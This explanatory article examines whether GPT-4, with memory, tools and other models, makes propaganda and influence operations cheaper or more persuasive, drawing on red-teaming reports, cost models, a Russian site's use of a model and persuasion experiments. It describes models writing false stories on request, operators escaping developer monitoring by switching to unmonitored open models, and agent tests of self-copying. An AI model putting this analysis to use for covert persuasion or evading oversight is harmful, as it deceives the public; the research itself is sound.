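# GPT-4 with memory, tools and other models: the concern about propaganda and disinformation

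## Language models, propaganda and the argument made in 2023

In March 2023, the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a program that writes text in response to text). Researchers and OpenAI itself warned that people could use such a model to run propaganda campaigns with far less labour than before. They expected the danger to grow once people connected the model to stored memory, software tools or other models. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, but the concern remains, and much of the current debate about AI and propaganda is a version of an argument developed between 2019 and 2023.

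### What a language model is

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers feed it text, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the numbers so that the predictions improve. GPT-2, the subject of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word across 8 million web pages. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the result to Breaking Defense (2021) as a very capable autocomplete. Web pages contain news reports, translations, summaries and arguments, and a program that can continue any of these can also write them.

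A model trained only to predict text is awkward to use, though. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, give the example of typing in "What is 15 times 37?" The user wants 555, but the model may just as easily continue the text with another exam question. Developers therefore train the model a second time, on a smaller scale, to follow instructions. For GPT-4, they used human feedback to reward the kind of answer people preferred. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the finished model scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10 percent. GPT-4 also made up facts, a fault known as hallucination.

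A language model without added memory keeps nothing from one session to the next. Its parameters stay fixed after training, and it composes each answer from those parameters and the text in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. The window empties when a session ends. If GPT-4 spent an afternoon posing as a retired nurse in Ohio, it would have no record of that persona the next morning unless a person or a program had saved notes and put them back into the window. Such notes are an external memory. GPT-4 also knew little of events after September 2021, when most of its training data ended.

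A language model by itself also cannot act. It produces text, but it cannot open an account or send a message. The Alignment Research Center, a research group to which OpenAI gave early access, tested GPT-4 as an agent, meaning a model run in a loop that chooses actions, uses tools and reacts to the results. Its staff had to supply the loop, a small program that ran the code GPT-4 wrote and let it delegate work to copies of itself. Even with this program, the early versions failed to copy themselves or acquire resources. Another tester connected the model to a literature search, a web search and a tool that checked a chemical supplier's catalogue. The combined system started from a leukaemia drug and found related compounds that a buyer could order, which the model alone could not have looked up.

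### Four terms and three hard cases

An influence operation is an organised effort to shift what an audience thinks, says or does while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and colleagues define the term a little more widely, as covert or deceptive efforts to influence a target audience's opinions, whoever is speaking and whether or not the message is true. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the operation, and a persona is an invented identity that an account posts under. Propaganda means messages made to serve an actor's political aim, whether true, false or mixed.

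Disinformation is false or misleading content spread with intent to deceive, and misinformation is false content spread without that intent. The European Commission's *European democracy action plan* (2020) makes nearly the same distinction; its example of misinformation is a person who shares a false story with friends and family in good faith. Researchers at NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of strategic communications, point out that these words describe content, whereas "influence operation" describes illegitimate methods, often used to serve a hidden interest. Using "disinformation" for everything obscures the difference between content and methods, which matters in some awkward cases.

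Suppose a government runs two hundred accounts that pose as local residents and promote an accurate newspaper report about a rival's corruption. The posts are propaganda and the campaign is an influence operation, but the story is true, so it is not disinformation. The deception concerns who is speaking, so a fact-checker who read only the posts would pass all of them. The OECD's *Facts not Fakes* uses "malinformation" for accurate information that people share to cause harm. In *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021), the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, proposed dropping "disinformation" as the name for what foreign actors do. Its replacement term describes a pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, which can follow a hack-and-leak, in which intruders steal documents and publish them.

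Suppose a chatbot makes up a closing time and tells a voter that the polls close at seven when they close at eight. This is misinformation, because nobody meant to deceive. It becomes disinformation if someone who knows the right time spreads the wrong one anyway. If an operator had planted the wrong time where the chatbot would find it, that would be disinformation from the start, although a voter who repeated it in good faith would only be misinformed.

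The last case is a party that has a language model write an advert, checks the facts and publishes it under its own name. This is propaganda in the neutral sense and nothing else, and the reader knows who is speaking. If the party paid citizens to post the same text as their own opinion, it would be running an influence operation. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign*, by Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, gives a similar example of a citizen who promotes an agenda for a foreign or domestic actor and does not mention the funding. The use of AI does not determine which term applies in any of the three cases, so a count of AI-written posts is a poor measure of influence operations.

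### From GPT-2 to the eve of GPT-4

The public argument over language models and propaganda began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate faked posts and phishing mail. The model was weak by later standards. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on well-covered topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI chose what it called a staged release, publishing progressively larger versions so that outsiders had time to study each one. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8 percent of the full size and the next about a quarter, while selected research institutions examined the whole model.

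OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 later that year. In its *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it acknowledged that others had by then released larger models, but it kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release. The company had said from the start that other researchers could reproduce its work. The delay gave researchers some months to study the model and could not have given them much longer.

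GPT-3 came out in 2020, and researchers at CSET got access to test it on the work of a disinformation campaign. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021, reports the results on six tasks. GPT-3 excelled at producing varied short messages on a set theme with little human help, and it did well at developing a headline into a story. It rewrote news articles to a new slant reasonably well, though on a small sample. It easily imitated the style of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the researchers could not say how followers would respond. For the other two tasks, writing messages that divide people by race or religion and messages that change minds, they paired the model with a human editor. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 wrote and people selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

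That last result has drawn the most attention and needs the most careful interpretation. People chose which messages to show, so the model did not produce the result alone, and the study measured survey answers, not votes. The researchers spoke of "plausibility—but not inevitability". They also used as a benchmark the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that posed as American activists online around the 2016 election. The Russian effort to interfere in that election had relied on hundreds of people, and Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes the CSET finding that no autonomous system of the time could replace the entire agency.

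Tech Policy Press reported in the same period that Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that tracked propaganda campaigns, was worried about synthetic text produced in bulk. She then joined colleagues from CSET and OpenAI on the study that gave the debate its usual terms. Goldstein and colleagues held a workshop with 30 specialists in October 2021 and published the study in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 was released. They sorted the likely changes using the researcher Camille François's scheme, which divides a campaign into actors, behaviour and content.

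Cheaper text would tempt more actors into running operations and would favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. Behaviour would change because campaigns could grow without more writers, and because tactics that had been too expensive would become affordable, above all one-to-one conversation between a chatbot and its target. A model could also write content for an operator who did not know the audience's language or manners. Platforms had often caught networks of fake accounts by their repeated wording, and a model could remove that clue by phrasing each message differently.

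The claim about cost rests on a short calculation. Let *w* be the hourly wage, *h* the number of posts a person can write in an hour and *r* the number of machine-written posts a person can check in an hour. Let *p* be the share of the model's posts that are good enough to use, and *c* the cost of generating one. A human-written post costs *w*/*h*. To get one usable post from the model, the operator has to generate and check 1/*p* of them on average, at a cost of (*c* + *w*/*r*)/*p*. For a model that is already built, *c* is close to zero, and the model is then cheaper whenever

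*r*/*h* > 1/*p*.

If one post in five is usable, the model saves money as soon as a person can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one. If someone paid $20 an hour can write ten posts or check a hundred in that hour, a usable post costs $2 by hand and $1 with the model. The condition is easy to meet, and this is the strongest part of the argument, but it covers only the writing. The operator still has to obtain accounts, keep them from being deleted and find readers. An operator who trains a model from scratch for one short campaign also faces a large *c*.

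Goldstein and colleagues questioned whether propagandists would need more capable models. If most operations work by flooding distracted people with short posts, and models already write such posts well enough, an operator has little reason to use anything more advanced. But models in 2022 could manage little interactivity or long dialogue, and the researchers thought this could change as models grew or as programmers combined them with other software and chained several models together.

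### The argument in six premises

OpenAI's own tests then suggested that GPT-4 would be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted content. Arranged in order, the claims circulating by spring 2023 make the following argument.

1. A language model writes usable propaganda more cheaply than people do.
2. An external memory lets the model keep up identities over time and adapt to particular readers.
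3. Other models and tools remove people from the remaining steps, such as choosing targets, posting, replying and measuring the response.
4. The output persuades.
5. The output reaches people and has effects that older propaganda would not have had.
6. Defences, from the model developer's rules to the removal of fake accounts, do not offset all this.

A modest version of the argument concludes only that influence operations become cheaper to run, whether or not they change anyone's mind. The premise about writing (1) is nearly enough to support this. If writing makes up a fifth of an operation's budget, free text saves a fifth at most, and any larger saving has to come from memory (2) or from tools and other models (3). Defences (6) affect the modest conclusion only if they raise an operator's other costs by as much as the model lowers the cost of text.

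A strong conclusion would be that language models change what populations believe or how elections turn out. This requires persuasion (4), reach and added effect (5), and the failure of defences (6). It also requires at least one of the first three premises, because otherwise the model would not have contributed to the change. Goldstein and colleagues describe two special cases that don't require persuasion. An operation may aim only to distract people from an unwelcome story, or it may leave them distrustful of everything they read, in which case being exposed may even help it. Anyone who relies on these cases still has to show that people were distracted or became distrustful, and that this mattered.

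The premise about reach and added effect is the hardest to establish, and this difficulty predates language models. Clicks and shares are poor measures of influence. Goldstein and colleagues cite a comparison of American Twitter users in late 2017, in which those who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts showed no substantial change in their political attitudes or engagement. They also cite a review that found strong evidence that long mass-media campaigns affect voting, among other things, but only sparse evidence for the effects of social media.

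Some past operations had real effects. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency organised a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have happened without it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the story that the United States government had made HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27 percent of African Americans believed it. Some of them surely had other reasons to distrust the government, but even if Soviet propaganda persuaded all of them, it did so without a language model. The strong conclusion therefore requires evidence of uplift, meaning what an operator can do with the model beyond what the same operator could do without it.

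## What GPT-4 could write on its own, and what that saved

The premise about writing (1) is that a language model's propaganda is good enough to use and costs less than propaganda written by people. OpenAI examined the first part, quality, before it released GPT-4. It reported the results in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks with a short section on disinformation and influence operations.

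### OpenAI's tests before release

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for red teaming, which meant trying to make GPT-4 misbehave. Their fields ranged from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, so only some dealt with propaganda. OpenAI compared an early version of the model, trained to follow instructions, with the version it launched, which was trained further to be helpful and harmless. Many of the risks OpenAI described came from the early version, which showed what GPT-4 would do with minimal safety measures.

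The testers' results suggested that GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. It produced plausible plans for achieving a propagandist's aims, such as setting two factions of a group against each other. When testers gave it personal details about a target, it wrote realistic messages to that person. Early signs also suggested that it could write in favour of autocratic governments in several languages, and that it picked up on faint hints about which side the user was on.

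The limit OpenAI named was hallucination. Made-up facts make the model less useful to a propagandist wherever reliability matters. Even an operator who spreads false claims wants to choose them. If a story about a minister's real expenses contains a quotation that the model made up, the minister can refute the quotation and ignore the expenses. On OpenAI's own tests of avoiding hallucinations, the launch version scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on open questions and 29 points higher when the model had to keep to a text it was given, as it would when rewriting an existing news story.

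All of this is based on the judgement of specialists who tried the model. The disinformation section contains no score for propaganda, no comparison with working propagandists on the same tasks and no measured effect on readers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had cherry-picked the examples it printed. In three of them, the early version wrote a recruiting comment for a terrorist group, a profile for an extremist's account and posts meant to frighten women in San Francisco away from abortion clinics. The launch version refused all three requests, but three cherry-picked examples don't show how often it would refuse.

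### What the released model agreed to write

NewsGuard, a company that keeps a database of false news stories, tested the launch version of GPT-4 in the month it came out. Three of its analysts asked the model to write 100 false stories, using the same requests NewsGuard had given GPT-3.5 in January (Arvanitis, Sadeghi and Brewster, 2023, in *Misinformation Monitor*). GPT-4 wrote all 100, whereas GPT-3.5 had written 80 and declined the other 20. GPT-4 added a disclaimer to 23 of its responses, compared with 51 for GPT-3.5.

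The analysts used leading requests, and they counted a response as misinformation even if the model went on to correct it. They also judged GPT-4's text more persuasive than GPT-3.5's, but did not test this on readers. On one conspiracy theory about a school shooting, GPT-4 wrote about twice as much as GPT-3.5 and gave names and a type of weapon where GPT-3.5 had stayed general. The disclaimers matter to someone who comes across the text unedited, but hardly matter for an influence operation, because an operator can easily delete them.

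OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. That claim and NewsGuard's result can both be true. OpenAI said its internal tests covered categories such as hate speech, advice on self-harm and advice on crime, and a model can improve at refusing such requests while still writing a false story when asked.

Later models still refused inconsistently. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, gave 13 models, including GPT-4, 2,200 malicious requests about British politics. The requests covered news articles, fake account profiles, posts and replies. Most models broadly complied without having to be tricked, and the few that refused also refused harmless requests about elections. *InfoOps Bench*, a 2026 test of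 whether current models will write social media content for influence operations, similarly found that many of the safer models were safe because they avoided political content altogether. A developer can evidently make a model refuse this work, but the model then tends to refuse some legitimate requests too, such as those from a campaign volunteer or a teacher.

Williams and colleagues also ran experiments, with a total sample of 2,340, on whether people could tell the models' text from human writing. Text from almost all the models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time, and text from two models did so more often than text written by people. But text that passes as human may still not persuade readers of what it says.

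### GPT-3 against real propaganda

The clearest measurement of whether such text persuades people used an older model, GPT-3. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each article, they had GPT-3 write three more on the same subject, giving it a sentence or two with the original's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as a guide to style.

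In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent read articles on two of the subjects, some original and some by GPT-3, and gave an opinion on the other four without reading anything. They summed up each article's main point in a sentence, for example that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, and asked respondents whether they agreed.

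| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the main point |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the subject | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all 18 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, without two articles that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, working from better-written input | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, better-written input and the best of three articles | 52.7% |

GPT-3 by itself came within four percentage points of the real propaganda, and a little human help closed the gap. To get the 45.6 percent, a person only had to read the articles and discard the two that failed to make the point. The 52.7 percent is less reliable because it counts only the article, out of three on each subject, that respondents agreed with most. The highest of three noisy results is partly due to luck, and an editor choosing before the survey would sometimes pick a different article.

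The original articles were not hard to match, since only 38.7 percent of respondents found them trustworthy and barely half thought them well written. Respondents also read the articles because a survey showed them the text, which no operator can arrange. Still, the experiment compared the model's writing with articles propagandists had published, which OpenAI's red teaming of GPT-4 did not do. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues expected newer models, including GPT-4, to do at least as well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can now match human experts at writing convincing static text, as distinct from conversation.

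### A propaganda site that changed its method

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Russian influence operation began using a language model. The operation's website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied stories from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced their names with its own. From 20 September the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still often matched a story published elsewhere on the same day. One article from 20 September carried a leftover notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

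The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before. The researchers left the two months just before the switch out of this comparison because output had fallen then, and including them would have exaggerated the model's effect.

They also identified 28 topics in the articles statistically and measured how widely each article was spread across them. This measure, called entropy, is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as an article mixes more of them. Its average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The average is an indirect sign of the site's breadth, because it describes the typical article and a site could cover many more topics without raising it. A separate comparison found much more about guns and crime, and less American domestic news, in October than in June. The site also began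 taking many of its stories from Fox News and Russian state media, with the model translating where necessary.

In the test of persuasion, 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main points. The older set raised it slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance. Respondents found the website equally credible in both periods.

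The argument about cost doesn't fit DC Weekly well, because the site had no writers to replace. Copying a story is cheaper than having a model rewrite it, so cheaper writing cannot explain the rise in output. The rise might have come from a wider choice of stories to rewrite or from the operators' use of the model to score stories for importance, but Wack and colleagues could not rule out some other change inside the operation. The gain in the text itself is more certain. With a model older than GPT-4, the site produced articles that a search engine would not match to their originals and that had whatever slant the operators wanted. Before using the model, the operators had been limited to outlets that already wrote with the right slant.

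### The price of a usable post

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, worked out what a language model would save an operator who does pay for writing. The calculation has the same form as the earlier one. With an hourly wage *w*, *r* drafts checked in an hour, a cost *c* to generate each draft and a usable share *p*, which here includes drafts that need a light edit, a usable post costs

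(*w*/*r* + *c*)/*p*.

In a hypothetical case, a writer earns $10 an hour and writes five posts an hour, at $2.00 each. A reviewer on the same wage checks 100 drafts an hour, at $0.10 each, and each draft costs $0.001 to generate. If half the drafts are usable, a usable post costs ($0.10 + $0.001)/0.5, or about $0.20, a tenth of the cost of a human-written post. The next table keeps the wage and the cost of generation fixed and varies the other two figures.

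| Drafts checked per hour | 90% usable | 50% usable | 25% usable | 10% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.01 |
| 50 | $0.22 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $2.01 |
| 20 | $0.56 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $5.01 |
| 10 | $1.11 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $10.01 |

The saving disappears wherever the price reaches $2.00. If a reviewer reads 100 drafts an hour, the model can still save money when nine drafts in ten are unusable, but if the reviewer reads only ten an hour, more than half must be usable. In the first row, nearly all the cost is the reviewer's pay and only about 1 percent is generation, so a cheaper model would make almost no difference there.

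Hallucination also affects this calculation, because it adds to the time spent on review. A reviewer can check a post at a glance if it only has to sound angry. If it makes claims about a real court case, someone has to check names and dates, and the operator moves down the table. Musser points out that a reviewer who takes time to repair weak drafts raises the usable share but lowers the number checked.

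Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations. No one had measured how much faster a propagandist can check a post than write one, so Musser assumed checking was two to ten times as fast, a range borrowed mainly from studies of programmers who use code-writing models. Musser then drew values at random from these ranges 10,000 times and averaged the results. A human-written post cost $0.44 on average, and using the model broke even when about 25 percent of its drafts were usable.

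If 75 percent were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over ten million posts, roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them. Musser's ranges around these averages are wide, at 12 to 51 percent for the break-even point and $430,000 to $9.4 million for the saving. The invented example saves more, 90 percent, because its reviewer works twenty times as fast as its writer, while the top of Musser's range is ten times.

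The formula also shows that switching from GPT-3 to GPT-4 saved an operator little money. In the experiment by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 16 of GPT-3's 18 articles made the intended point. If that means 89 percent of its drafts were usable, a perfect model would lower the cost of a usable article by at most 11 percent, unless it also made checking faster. Most of the saving was available before GPT-4's release in March 2023, at least for short texts.

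Articles cost more than posts, and the saving on them looks even larger. In the 2024 preprint of their study, Williams and colleagues used a Chinese content service's price to estimate that ten human-written articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month. Google's Gemini could generate the same number for $0.30, and Llama 3, which an operator can download and run on a rented machine, for $9. These prices don't include checking the articles. If someone paid $10 an hour spent five minutes on each of the month's 300 articles, checking would add $250. The operator would still save about 94 percent, but with Gemini the total would be hundreds of times the cost of generating the text.

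### Monitored and unmonitored models

OpenAI can see what people ask GPT-4 to write and can close an account that it catches producing propaganda. Musser treats this as a tax. If each draft has a probability *λ* of giving the operator away, and starting again with a new account costs *P*, then every draft costs an extra *λP* on average, and a usable post costs

(*w*/*r* + *c* + *λP*)/*p*.

Suppose that in the invented example a new account takes an hour of work, which costs $10. If the developer catches one draft in a hundred, each draft costs ten cents more on average, and the cost of a usable post rises from $0.20 to $0.40. If the developer catches one in ten, a usable post costs $2.20 and it is cheaper for the operator to hire writers. In CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser similarly estimates that detecting less than about 0.1 percent of drafts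 makes little difference, while detecting 10 percent removes the reason to use the model. Musser calls the 10 percent rate extremely hard to achieve in practice.

The tax works only while the operator has no other model to use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer does not see what people do with it. Suppose one is available in the invented example and 45 percent of its drafts are usable instead of 50, so each post costs $0.22. The monitored model's developer can then add about two cents to the cost of a post before the operator switches. Musser estimates that if the open model performs 90 percent as well and both models produce usable text more than half the time, the best possible monitoring costs an operator less than $250,000 over ten million posts.

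Musser assumed that an operator could download an open model and adapt it to propaganda for $600. He found that it would pay for itself after roughly 130,000 posts if it worked as well as a monitored model with a detection rate of 0.1 percent. Training a new model from scratch, at an assumed $4.6 million, would pay for itself only after about 410 million posts. The Chinese government's commenters post close to that many a year, by one estimate, but many officials share the work and none of them has a reason to pay for a model.

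In 2023 the best models were mostly private, and Musser expected propagandists to try those first. The gap between private and open models has mattered less since then. Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, was one of the two best performers in the tests by Williams and colleagues. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compares French articles from Storm-1516, a Russian influence campaign, with the output of seven models and concludes that the operators most likely used models of the Llama 3 family. This is an inference from the text, but it fits the prediction that operators would turn to models whose use nobody monitors.

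A refusal counts as an unusable draft in the formula, so training a model to refuse lowers *p*. But as with monitoring, an operator can switch to an alternative, so refusals deter the operator only if the alternatives also refuse or write much worse.

### Whether writing was ever the main expense

Before GPT-4 came out, some researchers objected that influence operations were so cheap that a language model would save them little. Musser concedes much of this, since maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts, and therefore assumes an outlet that has already paid for its accounts and only has to decide how to produce the posts.

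Musser cites a 2014 BuzzFeed News report that put the budget of Russia's Internet Research Agency at $10 million, with half set aside for cash payments, probably the wages of its 600 employees. If every employee had been a writer and a model had cut the cost of writing by two thirds, the agency would have saved about a third of its budget. The actual saving would have been smaller, because some employees did other work.

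The volume of posts suggests a smaller saving. Twitter's published data on fake accounts, which partly cover October 2018 to December 2021, contain about 5 million tweets from Russian campaigns. At Musser's figure of about 30 cents saved per post, a model would have saved their operators $1.5 million over three years. The data are far from complete, so the real saving is higher, perhaps several times higher. Even so, a government that wants an influence operation would hardly base its decision on such an amount.

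Some operations never paid for original text. DC Weekly copied its articles, and many of the Egyptian and Saudi posts in Twitter's data were automated quotations from the Quran. A language model saves such operators nothing on writing, but it can give them better text. It avoids repeated wording and makes far fewer of the mistranslated idioms that have helped investigators recognise fake accounts. Musser's estimate of the savings leaves out this gain in quality, which may be worth more than the money saved.

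The objection is weakest for small operators. At the invented prices, 10,000 posts cost $20,000 from a human writer and $2,000 with a model, and a person with a grievance and some savings can afford $2,000. The operator still has to find readers for the posts. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues add that propagandists who save on text can spend the money on fake accounts and convincing websites, the more expensive parts of an operation.

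Propagandists also don't always adopt a tool that would save them money. Musser suggests that a department whose standing depends on its number of staff has no reason to replace them. Deepfakes (faked videos and images of real people) remained a minor part of Russia's operations for years after the technology existed, though some analysts had expected Russia to flood the West with them. Musser takes this as a sign that ease of use matters more to propagandists than what a tool can do at its best. ChatGPT was easy to use, and by the summer of 2023 networks of Twitter accounts were posting its stock refusals, apparently because nobody had read the text before posting it.

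## What an external memory adds

Premise (2), on memory, covers both maintaining an identity and adapting to particular readers. A programmer could add an external memory to GPT-4 with ordinary software, and researchers published a detailed design the month after GPT-4's release. How much this helps an influence operation depends on the memory's intended use. Researchers have mostly studied adapting messages to a reader, and the results are weaker than many people expected.

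### How a stored record gets back to the model

People use the word "memory" for several parts of a system. One is the context window, which lasts only for a session. Another is retrieval, which looks up documents in a store or on the web and places them in the window before the model answers. The system may not have written those documents, as with a party's manifesto. A third is a lasting record, a note the system saves in one session to use in later ones, such as a note that a reader's son no longer has a school bus. An external memory needs both lasting records and a way to return them to the window.

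The simplest method is to give the model everything in memory. According to *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in AI assistants, software extracts and saves short statements about the user, after each turn of the conversation in ChatGPT and at the end of each session in Anthropic's Claude. The model then receives the saved statements and the user's new question as one text. Many assistants on the market include all the saved statements every time.

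Saved notes can cause problems even when they are accurate. *PersistBench* tests for leakage, in which the model brings up a fact from one part of a user's life where it doesn't belong, and for sycophancy, in which the notes lead the model to tell users what they want to hear. Leakage would trouble a propaganda operator because an account that mentions a reader's illness in an argument about taxes reveals that somebody is keeping notes. Sycophancy would also undermine the operator's work, since an account that agrees with the reader isn't persuading them.

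Returning every note also stops working once the notes no longer fit in the model's context window. The notes on one reader will often fit, but a persona's own history after two years of daily posts may not, and the software then has to select which notes to return.

### The design of *Generative Agents*

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) published the best-known method of choosing which memories to retrieve. They used it in a harmless setting, a small simulated town called Smallville, similar to the computer game The Sims. The behaviour of its 25 characters came from GPT-3.5, as access to GPT-4 was still by invitation. *Generative Agents* suggested uses such as more believable game characters and rehearsals for difficult conversations.

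Each character has a memory stream, which is a list of records in plain English. A record might read "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries", and it carries the time of its creation and the time the software last retrieved it. Whenever a character has to act, the software gives every record a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance.

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a percent for every hour of game time since the record was last retrieved, so it halves in just under six days. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the software creates the record. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how close the record's meaning is to the current situation. The software turns both texts into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compares the two.

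The software then rescales each of the three values to run from 0 to 1, adds them up, and copies the highest-scoring records into the context window until the window is full. In Smallville, two characters called Sam and Latoya met, and Latoya mentioned a photography project. The invented scores below show what could happen when they meet again a week later and the window has room for two records.

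| Record in Sam's memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is running for mayor | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Latoya is working on a photography project | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sam ate breakfast this morning | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A month-old record gets almost no score for recency, so it is retrieved only if it is important or closely related to the current situation. The model is given the record about the project but not the one about breakfast. In the real simulation, Sam later greeted Latoya by asking how her project was going.

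The model can infer little from raw records, so Park and colleagues added a step called reflection. When the importance scores of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the software gives the model the 100 latest records and asks it which general questions those records could answer. It then retrieves the records relevant to each question, has the model draw conclusions from them, and saves these as new records. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often but barely knew. With reflection, he chose Maria, because the model had concluded that they both cared about research.

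An operator would find reflection the most useful part, because it could condense forty scattered remarks by a reader into a one-line note that she distrusts the council and worries about her son.

The researchers tested the design by interviewing the characters with parts of the memory switched off, and found that each part contributed to how believable they were. The most common errors were failing to retrieve the right record, embellishing a memory with invented details, and speaking too formally. The simulation covered only two days of game time, so it gives little evidence of how the characters would behave over months. Park and colleagues also recognized the risk of misuse, and recommended keeping logs of such agents, partly to guard against tailored persuasion.

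According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme, and coding agents still apply the general idea of an agent managing its own memory when they keep notes files for themselves.

### Two accounts and one reader

Suppose two accounts promote the same cause, write equally well, and both pose as a father of two. In May, a reader called Ruth tells both that the council has cut her son's school bus, and in June she writes to both again. Only the first account has a record of the May exchange.

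The second account might now say that it has no children. Its operator can prevent this without keeping notes on Ruth, by putting the same paragraph about the persona into the context window at the start of every session. A longer history, including opinions and anecdotes the persona has already posted, needs an external store, but that store still contains nothing about readers.

The first account can also ask Ruth about the bus. If the May exchange took place in a public thread, the second account's software could find it, because the social network has kept a record. A private record helps only when the exchange happened somewhere the software can't search.

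Finally, the first account's notes may show that Ruth ignored an article about taxes but replied at length to a question about the bus. Using this information requires a record of what the account tried and how she responded, which is different from a list of facts about her.

A person with a notebook could do all of this, so the advantage of an external memory is the labour it saves. If someone paid $10 an hour spends two minutes rereading notes before each reply, the reading alone adds about 33 cents per reply. In Musser's invented example, a usable post written with a model cost about 20 cents. Giving thousands of readers personal attention was expensive because somebody had to look up the notes on each one, which software can do for almost nothing.

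There is reasonably good evidence that a memory can keep a persona consistent, and at least one real operation has kept structured records for its personas. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) put persistent identities and memory first in their definition of a malicious swarm, a group of AI-controlled accounts working towards a shared goal. They project that such accounts will settle in communities and gradually shift the discussion. Neither their paper nor the Smallville simulation measures whether readers believe an account more because its story has stayed consistent for months.

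### Messages fitted to a known reader

Several experiments have tested whether knowing about the reader makes a message more persuasive. In the largest of the early ones, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked 8,587 Americans for up to ten facts about themselves, such as age, occupation, religion and party. Most of them then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had written on the spot about one of four political issues, while a control group read nothing. Some messages were generic, some drew on one to nine of the reader's real attributes, and others drew on false attributes to check whether accuracy mattered.

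| Message from GPT-4 | Average shift towards its position, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Generic | 6.20 |
| Fitted to the reader's real attributes | 4.83 |
| Fitted to false attributes | 3.12 |

The generic messages did slightly better than the ones fitted to a reader's attributes, though the difference could easily be chance. Each extra attribute added only 0.13 points, which could also be chance. On sanctions against China, the generic message was clearly ahead, at 11.94 points against 7.29. Messages based on false attributes were only half as persuasive as generic ones, a gap that is unlikely to be chance, so an operator whose notes on a reader are wrong may be worse off than one with no notes.

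Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best on nearly everyone. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have represented particular groups' views inaccurately, or reduced each group to a stereotype that put its members off. Readers of tailored messages were also 3 percentage points more likely to say that an AI had written them, which is a drawback for a covert campaign.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, seemed to find the opposite. In their study, 900 people in the United States debated either another person or GPT-4 online for ten minutes, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the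 debate. The table shows how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

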